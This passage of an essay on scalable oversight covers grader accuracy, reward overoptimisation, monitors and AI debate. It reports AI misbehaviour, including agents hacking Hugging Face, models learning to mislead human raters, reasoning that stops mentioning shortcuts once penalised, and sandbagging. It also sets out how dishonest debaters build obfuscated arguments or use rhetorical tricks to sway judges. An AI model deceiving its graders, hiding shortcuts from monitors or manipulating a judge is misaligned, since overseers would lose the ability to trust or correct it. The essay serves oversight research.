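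Other critics reply that Wentworth's examples of household goods don't refute the claim that checking is easier than making. A person who could never make a water bottle can tell whether it leaks, which is all the claim requires. Wentworth accepts that some properties are easy to check, but says that these rarely include everything that matters. A chair may feel comfortable in the shop and still cause a sore neck months later. Both sides can be right, because checking can be easier than making and still not be good enough to rely on.

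### What makes a task checkable

A formal criterion, a witness, or a quick, reversible trial can each let people check work they could not do themselves. It is therefore more useful to ask which aids an overseer has than whether checking is generally easier than doing the work.

| Task | What the overseer can use | What may escape the check |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | A formal criterion: the kernel accepts the proof | A formal statement with the wrong meaning |
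| Find a security hole | A witness: an input that breaks in | Other holes |
| Speed up a website | A quick, reversible trial | Rare failures and hidden flaws |
| Choose a company's strategy | None for the decision as a whole | Most of what matters |

Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while anyone can quickly check that it works. A visitor can only check what the site shows, though, and wouldn't notice that it was leaking passwords. When the weaker party checks a change by trying it, the change also needs to be reversible. A company can restore the old version of its website in minutes, but once it has sold its shipping business, it can't buy it back at the old price.

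An overseer can sometimes make a task easier to check by asking for the work in a different form. The directors could ask the consultant for the invoices that show rising fuel costs, and for a forecast of next quarter's freight rates, which they can compare with the actual rates in three months. If the invoices are fake or the forecast is badly wrong, the directors have reason to doubt the consultant's advice before they sell anything. But selling could still be a mistake even if both are accurate, and the directors have only their own judgement and the consultant's to rely on for that decision.

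## When the overseer's ability is the binding limit

The *binding limit* on a result is the only input whose improvement would improve the result. If directors have to judge a consultant's advice to sell their shipping business but don't understand freight markets, the binding limit is their own ability, and another month with the documents won't help them much. If they understand freight but have never seen the fuel invoices, the binding limit is access to information, and a course in economics won't help.

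### Ground truth, authority, access and time

Ground truth is the binding limit when the outcome can't yet be observed. Anyone can check a forecast of rain for tomorrow by waiting a day, even if they know no meteorology. But nobody can yet score a forecast for 2080, and a better meteorologist would only have a better-informed opinion of it.

Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes to produce more ground truth about AI models by turning questions about them into programs. For example, to test whether a model treats users differently once it has inferred something about who they are, a program could send it the same requests with and without clues about the user and measure how the answers differ. Running the program gives the true result of that experiment, even to someone who could not have predicted it. Steinhardt wants to train an AI assistant on a large number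 of these programs and their results. This is still a research plan, and someone would have to decide whether each program captures the question.

Overseers may also know the right answer but lack the authority to act on it. In January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in such cold weather, as better engineers would also have done. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight.

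In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers tried to work out what the agents had done. Access and time both affected how much they could learn. They spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits. They started with about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and after they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. Until the last visit, they thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of some project, when it was the name of an agent.

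The researchers now had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would total roughly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. The researchers therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

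METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Human ability was therefore probably not the binding limit for a single transcript. But the researchers could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI, so they accepted a faster but less reliable reader.

### Must a controller match what it controls?

A more general argument against weak overseers is that a controller must be at least as complex as the thing it controls. Its usual basis is the *law of requisite variety*, which Ashby published in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. The law concerns a regulator that tries to keep an outcome steady while disturbances push it around. Ashby used "variety" for the number of possibilities that one can tell apart. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the regulator's response is the same,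 then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

In terms of entropy, H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response).

Suppose a disturbance moves a dial with 12 positions, and a regulator then tries to turn it back to zero. A regulator that can turn the dial by any number of steps will always succeed. One that can turn it only by 0, 4 or 8 steps can at best ensure that it ends in one of 12/3 = 4 positions. Intelligence doesn't change this limit, so a genius with three possible turns does worse than a simple machine with twelve. The machine needs only a way to see the dial and a twelve-line table of which turn to make.

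The law also depends on its condition about disturbances and outcomes, which fails when one response has the same effect whatever the disturbance. A fuse can do only one thing, but it can protect a house against thousands of different electrical faults because cutting the current stops them all. Similarly, the amateur chess player can stop his engine by switching off the computer, but he can't win games that way. An overseer who may refuse any piece of work needs only two responses to keep bad work out, but has to tell good work from bad to get anything useful done.

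In a 1970 paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, Roger Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. This is a weaker result than the title suggests, because a regulator can meet this requirement without understanding what it regulates. A thermostat does so by turning on the heating whenever the temperature is below 19 degrees.

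Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, show what weak overseers can do with a safe default, such as taking no action. A strong agent rates the actions it could take. Several overseers also score each action, and the method adds up how far these scores differ from their scores for the default. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

U − λΔ,

where U is the agent's own rating, Δ is the total difference and λ sets the level of caution. After each action, somebody observes whether it caused a violation, and the method updates λ:

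new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here ℓ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate people are willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5%, a violation raises λ by 0.95η and a safe action lowers it by 0.05η, so one violation cancels 19 safe actions. If more than one action in 20 were a violation, λ would keep rising until the agent always took the default action.

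In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers kept a deliberately misaligned coding agent close to the chosen violation rate. The method works even if the overseers have poor judgement, provided that they score harmful actions at least slightly differently from the default. With poor judgement, the agent does less useful work because it has to fall back on the default more often. The method also depends on ground truth, because somebody has to notice every violation afterwards. It controls only the average violation rate, so it offers little protection if a single violation could be a disaster.

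### When a good grader is not good enough

An overseer depends much more on its judgement when it must produce useful work than when it only has to prevent harm. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 answers are right, the grader accepts 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of the accepted answers are right.

On a harder task, only 5% of 1,000 answers are right. The grader is as good as before, accepting 45 of the 50 right answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, but the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 32%. Suppose developers then train the system to win this grader's approval, and its wrong answers become so convincing that the grader accepts half of them. It then accepts 475 wrong answers along with the 45 right ones, and the share falls to 9%.

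| Answers that are right | Wrong answers the grader accepts | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 50% | 9% |

On the hard task before this training, a grader that accepted every right answer would raise the share of accepted answers that are right only from 32% to 34%. Accepting fewer wrong answers would help far more, so the binding limit is the grader's ability to reject them. To get the share back to 90%, the grader would have to accept only about one wrong answer in 190, instead of one in ten. A better system that got half the answers right would also restore the 90% with the same grader.

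A second grader may also help, depending on which mistakes it makes. If two graders make independent errors and an answer has to satisfy both, they accept 81% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. On the hard task, 81% of the accepted answers are then right, and three such graders raise that share to about 97%. If the graders all make the same errors, the share stays at 32% however many there are.

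How well an overseer does therefore depends on how difficult the task is, whether the overseer's errors are random or systematic, and how strongly the system has been optimised to win the overseer's approval.

### Hard questions and rare events

Recchia and colleagues gave people questions that most of them could not answer, about law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and without help people got 55% right, little better than guessing. After discussing the questions with GPT-3.5, an old and fairly weak model, they got 71% right. The model alone got 75% right, so people would have done better to accept its answer every time.

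In the experiment where online research made people more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers, the participants got 74% right. Ten other people who did their research without AI got 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answers did harm, but the main group gained no obvious benefit from seeing them.

In an earlier, more encouraging study, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise gave the model's answer. This strategy works while people and models know different things, but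 stops working once the model knows everything the people know.

Rare events cause the same problem as rare right answers. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, asked several models to look for misbehaviour in transcripts that human reviewers had labelled. At a threshold where they wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases of *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do.

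Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains sandbagging. Among 100,000 transcripts, an auditor with these error rates would catch 80 of the 100 real cases and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 63 would be real. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case.

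### Overseers that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one AI model to judge another, and two models with similar training may be wrong about the same things. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simply counting agreements would be misleading, because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, independent models will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. A standard correction is

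(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models actually match on 94% of questions, this gives 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Goel's team refined this measure to also account for whether the models gave the same wrong answer and how confident they were.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" found that models acting as judges gave higher ratings to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. In weak-to-strong training, students gained more from teachers that were less like them. The most worrying result is that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. A second AI judge may therefore help less than the calculation for independent graders implies, and may help even less as models improve. A weaker judge with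 a different background can be more useful than a stronger one that shares the system's blind spots.

### Training against the overseer

The harder developers train a system to satisfy an imperfect judge, the more the judge's mistakes matter. With enough of this training, the judge's score may keep rising while the true quality of the work declines, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models in place of human raters because human ratings are expensive.

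Researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of the small reward models and scored the results with the large one. The large model's score rose at first and later fell.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. One way to optimise is to write n answers and keep the one that the small reward model likes best. In that case the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the true score closely follows

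R = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning, the formula is

R = d(α − β log d).

The constant α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. By d = 4, or about 24 million answers, all the improvement has gone. The researchers proposed the first formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted results well for up to 60,000.

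Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved results, so the judge's ability mattered. But overoptimisation affected a language model with six billion parameters no more than one with 1.2 billion. Their true scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the small reward model overestimated both scores by almost the same amount. This is a little reassuring about overseeing stronger systems, although the experiment compared only two sizes, and both models were weak by current standards.

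Random errors in the judge do not explain why the true score eventually fell. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus random noise, and both are normally distributed. The expected improvement in true quality is then

improvement in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better. Choosing more strictly still helps, but only half as much as the score suggests. A constant error matters even less because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a judge that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the answers correctly. True quality usually falls only when the judge makes larger errors in favour of the answers that optimisation finds, such as overrating long answers. Gao and colleagues likewise concluded that this simple kind of noise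 could not fully explain their results.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that judges with more reasoning ability are not necessarily more robust to overoptimisation.

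The number of judgements can also be the binding limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons they have collected, σ is how much answers vary in quality, and p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new question. Only the smaller of the two terms inside the brackets matters. If K is 4 and the logarithm is 9, collecting more comparisons doesn't raise the maximum gain, but raising K to 9 increases it from 2.8σ to 4.2σ. Raising K above 9 helps only if the developers also collect more comparisons, and they need about 2.7 times as many to raise the logarithm from 9 to 10.

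Aouad and colleagues tested this using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. The best gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, even when they added random noise that reversed about a third of the comparisons. For the smallest reward model, growth with log M fitted almost as well. Their theory covers random errors in the comparisons but not a bias shared across them, which more comparisons of the same kind would not remove.

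People can also become worse judges of a system as it is trained on their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used the standard method of training on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading comprehension and 18 on programming. This is the same kind of change that cut the grader's figure from 32% to 9%. The raters were short of time, so the limit may have been partly time rather than ability.

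Google accidentally ran a related experiment on a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote as it reasoned. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's full report, *Gemini 4 Argon*. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

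During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that penalising the reasoning changed what the model wrote. A more intelligent overseer could not have found a shortcut in reasoning that no longer mentioned it, so the training had made the overseer's access a tighter limit. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

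### Patients, owners and the experts they rely on

People often delegate work to experts they cannot judge. Economists call the person who delegates the *principal* and the person who does the work the *agent*. Patients and shareholders often do well as principals even though they know far less than their doctors and managers. They rely on arrangements that partly make up for this gap in knowledge.

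One of these is observable results. A patient cannot judge a heart bypass operation, even by watching it, but anyone can count how many patients die. Around 1990 New York State began publishing death rates for bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjusted rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. But David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that publishing these rates in New York and Pennsylvania had also led surgeons to favour healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse as a result. A death rate can therefore become a poor guide once surgeons have a reason to lower it.

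Reputation works only if customers eventually find out how good the work was. Felix Gottschalk and colleagues sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 28% of them recommended treatment. An ordinary patient who accepted would never learn that the filling was unnecessary, and might recommend the dentist to friends.

A rival has a reason to look for mistakes that the customer would miss. A second dentist can say that a tooth is healthy, and an investor who bets that a company's shares will fall makes money by finding problems in its accounts. Such investors were among the first to doubt Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its shareholders could benefit from these doubts without understanding the accounts, but only if they took the doubts seriously before the share price collapsed.

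Liability gives experts a reason to be careful even when nobody is watching, as long as the expected penalty exceeds what they could gain by being careless. If a builder saves £1,000 by using cheap wiring and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed £10,000. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI training, where an imperfect monitor may leave violations more rewarding on average than compliance.

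None of this makes experts perfectly faithful. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined the *agency costs* of a firm as what owners spend on monitoring managers, what managers spend on showing they can be trusted, and the loss that remains despite both. Owners tolerate the remaining loss because they still do better than if they ran the firm themselves. This arrangement is reasonable when losses are limited and owners can replace the managers.

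Most of these arrangements depend on other people who are about as able as the expert. Surgeons sit on the boards that discipline surgeons, accountants check other accountants' work, and courts call doctors to give evidence in claims against other doctors. If an AI system were better at its work than any person, no human could fill this role. A rival AI system could, if it did not share the first system's mistakes and had a reason to report them. The developer could still be liable for harm, and people could still observe results that appear soon enough.

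## Debate between strong systems before a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea of a rival who points out an expert's mistakes into a game for training AI. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers to a question, and a less capable judge decides who wins.

### Narrowing a dispute

Debate is a zero-sum game in which two systems see the same question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner.

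Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater has a reason to raise whatever most damages the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to weigh every fact about the two places.

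A dispute about a sum shows how little the judge may have to do. Eight receipts are for £14, £9, £22, £5, £31, £8, £17 and £12. They add up to £118, but Alice says the total is £128. The judge asks her for the totals of the first four and the last four. Her two answers have to add up to £128, so at least one of them must be false. Bob says which one, and Alice then has to give totals for each half of that group.

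| Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| All eight receipts total 128 | 50 + 78 | The 78 (really 68) |
| The last four total 78 | 39 + 39 | The second 39 (really 29) |
| The last two total 39 | 17 + 22 | The 22 (really 12) |

The judge checks three small additions and reads only the last receipt, which shows £12, then rules for Bob. With a million receipts, the dispute would take 20 rounds. If Alice had told the truth, the last receipt would have matched her figure whichever groups Bob disputed.

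Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. If Alice lies about how many primes there are below a billion, about 30 rounds of halving the range narrow the dispute to a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime. They also compare debate to settling who is ahead in a game of Go by having two strong players finish it.

### What a weak judge could decide in theory

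To find out how much this could achieve, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time. Alice wins a debate about question q with best play if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until the judge accepts her claim. If nobody makes a statement, the judge can decide only questions in P. If Alice makes one statement, it can serve as a witness, so the judge can decide questions in NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can decide every question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover.

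A second debater helps when the checking depends on a black box, such as a person's opinion. Interactive proofs need only one prover, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem about interactive proofs fails in this case. The proof method turns the whole question into arithmetic, and nobody has a formula for whether a clause in a contract is fair. Two competing debaters don't need a formula, because they can narrow their dispute to one clause and ask a person.

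Optimal play means both debaters always make the best possible statement. For hard questions in PSPACE, this could take more computation than anyone will ever have. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem only as an analogy. Training also has to produce good play, which self-play does not guarantee. KataGo became superhuman at Go through self-play and still had a weakness that amateurs could exploit.

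### Four assumptions

Debate between real systems favours the truth only under further assumptions.

1. *A lie is harder to defend than to expose.* Irving and colleagues make this their central claim, and say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. It holds for the receipts, because Alice needs a new false figure in every round and Bob only has to point at it. It may fail if an accusation takes one sentence, the answer takes a page, and both sides get the same number of words.

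2. *The judge is right on small points.* Repeating a debate helps with random slips but not with consistent mistakes. If the judge always reads a handwritten 1 as a 7, Alice can put her lie on a receipt with a 1 in it.

3. *The debaters are matched and do not collude.* If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't see through. Two copies of one model are well matched, but they probably have the same blind spots. The scoring gives them no reason to collude, since one side's gain is the other's loss. But that assumes each system is trying to win. Two systems that both wanted the judge to approve a harmful plan could argue about its cost and never mention the harm.

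4. *The honest side can find the flaw.* Bob could expose Alice because he had added up the receipts himself. Suppose he had only seen that £118 had left the bank account. He would know that £128 was wrong, but not which half to dispute.

### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption that the honest side can find the flaw in a dishonest argument failed in 2020, when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that the dishonest side could often construct an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The honest side knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't say where the argument fails.

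They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors, and supports this with two subclaims: it has none below some number X, and none above X. Bob knows that at least one subclaim is false. But if he could reliably tell which, he could repeat the process and factor the number. If he guesses, after 20 splits he has about one chance in a million of having picked a false subclaim every time.

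Alice can make the same complaint about an honest argument. Bob might present a long proof that the quick test is reliable, and Alice might reply that it must contain an error, though she can't find it. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who defends it and another who insists it has a hidden flaw. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than following a proof. They found no comparable difference between the honest and dishonest arguments about physics.

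A dishonest debater can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaws are. She picks a claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues from that claim, then repeats the process. After ten steps, about five of her claims will probably be false, and with five false claims to build on she can defend almost anything. She doesn't know which claims are false, so questioning her won't reveal them.

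Random checks help only with some arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding that step. Now suppose the conclusion fails only if at least 100 steps are wrong. If the conclusion is false, the same 20 checks have about an 88% chance of finding a wrong step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments that are small enough or robust enough for this kind of checking. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument.

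Their result also narrows the theoretical claim. If the honest debater has only polynomial time, debate can support only conclusions that the debater could have verified, which reduces the range of questions it can settle from PSPACE to roughly NP. Some knowledge, possibly including much of what a model learns in training, may be impossible to express as an argument. For example, a dermatologist who has seen thousands of rashes can be justifiably 90% sure of a diagnosis without being able to give a layperson an argument to check step by step.

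### Writing out the whole argument

*Doubly-efficient debate*, the method that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, prevents obfuscation by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can then find any faulty step by reading the whole argument. He names a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a contract of 10,000 sentences, Bob has to read them all, but the judge may need to read only a few.

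Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. They extended these results to judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question, and formalised the main theorem for that case in Lean.

The drawback, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, is that an argument people can judge may be far too long to write, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. For example, a chess grandmaster may see at a glance that a position is won, but proving it to a beginner could take thousands of variations.

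### Asking for probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate* returns to exploring only part of a long argument, but gives Bob an easier job. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the game.

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
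4. They continue with that subclaim in the same way, until they reach one that the judge can settle.

Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. One can picture Alice's challenge as a bet at Bob's odds. If she bets that a subclaim is true, she wins 10p when it is and loses 90p when it isn't, so her average gain is

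0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 90p = 0.

Alice can profit only if she knows something that Bob's probabilities don't reflect. The 2025 paper proves that Bob can always find probabilities that she cannot profitably challenge, using not much more computation than she does.

However, Bob can also use this method to defeat a true claim. Suppose an honest argument has 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. If Bob gives each a probability of 99% and treats them as independent, the main claim's probability is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Each of his estimates is off by just one percentage point, so Alice has little to gain by challenging any of them. If the claim instead needed only half of 100 independent tests to succeed, lowering each probability to 99% would make almost no difference.

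The protocol therefore requires *stability*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims must not have a large effect on the main claim. An early version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given others), which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

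An honest prover with a stable argument can always win. If she can find only unstable arguments for the truth, she loses, but a dishonest prover still can't win on average. The method therefore rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones. This is the safer kind of error, but it could make debate useless for questions without stable arguments, and nobody knows how many important questions are like that. Many independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but the judge has to be able to tell that they are independent and not, for example, ten newspaper reports based on the same press release.

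### Experiments with hidden information

In most early experiments, the debaters could see something that the judge couldn't. Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Two debaters claimed that the image showed different digits and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without the debate.

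Later experiments used short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judge answered a question about a story without reading it, while the debaters could quote from it. Short debates did not help at first. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes a more successful study with student debaters from New York University. Judges reached about 84% accuracy, about ten percentage points better than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. But even after months of practice, judges were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions.

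Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with language models as debaters. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The opposite happened with consultancy because, as Recchia and colleagues recount, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, whether or not the consultants were right. *Empirical Progress on Debate* cautions that the model judge in this comparison was far too trusting and believed the consultant about 90% of the time. In a follow-up study with a better-calibrated judge, stronger debaters still made the judge more accurate.

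These gains are evidence that debate can make up for a judge's lack of access to the story. They are weaker evidence that it can make up for a lack of ability, since a judge who can rely on accurate quotations may not need to follow any difficult reasoning. Bowman notes that in a long enough debate, the debaters would end up quoting the whole story, and the judge could read it.

Giving the judge a little more access can even do harm. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of a 70-billion-parameter language model debated questions about invented countries, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge couldn't see the countries' descriptions, but could ask a fact-checking model whether they supported particular statements. The figures below are the percentages of debates the dishonest side won.

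| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 18.6 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 23.0 |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. With only a few, a judge sometimes confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side and then believed the rest because of it. This caused most of the smaller judge's new errors. The larger judge's new errors came mainly from the fact-checker, which rejected some honest statements over details that the descriptions didn't mention. A better fact-checker might have prevented those, but people make the first kind of error too, because they tend to trust someone who has just been right about something unimportant.

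### When the judge can see the problem

In a second 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Debate usually beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat having the weak judge answer the question alone. The judge alone is a harder baseline to beat than consultancy, because a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

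*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives more evidence about when debate helps. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer, another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The paper's version of consultancy left out the critic but let the proposer defend the answer it had chosen. The gains below are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

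| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. These differences plausibly explain the results, but five pairings are too few to separate their effect from that of a general difference in ability. The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

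When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, which matters most when right answers are rare. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique would have worked about as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that criticism can help a judge, but it hardly tests the theory's main idea that many rounds can narrow a dispute to something the judge can settle.

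### Human judges

Studies with people have mostly used factual questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after reading AI arguments that could cite scientific articles the judges couldn't see. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). About half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

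Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The judges in the debate group started less accurate, so they had more room to improve. The final difference of about nine points is also uncertain, because the five human experiments had only 507 participants in total. A weighted combination of several judges' votes brought accuracy to 65.3%. These debaters had no hidden text to quote, but they knew facts that the judges didn't, so this too was partly a test of giving judges access to information they lacked.

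The results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar models discuss their verdicts, judges in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. The opposite happened with more varied panels.

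Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or heavy emphasis on an early piece of information to sway readers. These rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

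The study was too small to show which tricks worked. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt might have less effect. More importantly, they left the other side's statements unchanged, so nobody pointed out the tricks. An opponent who did might cancel some of the effect. Still, training rewards debaters for whatever wins, and these tricks work as well for a false claim as for a true one.

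### Training systems to debate

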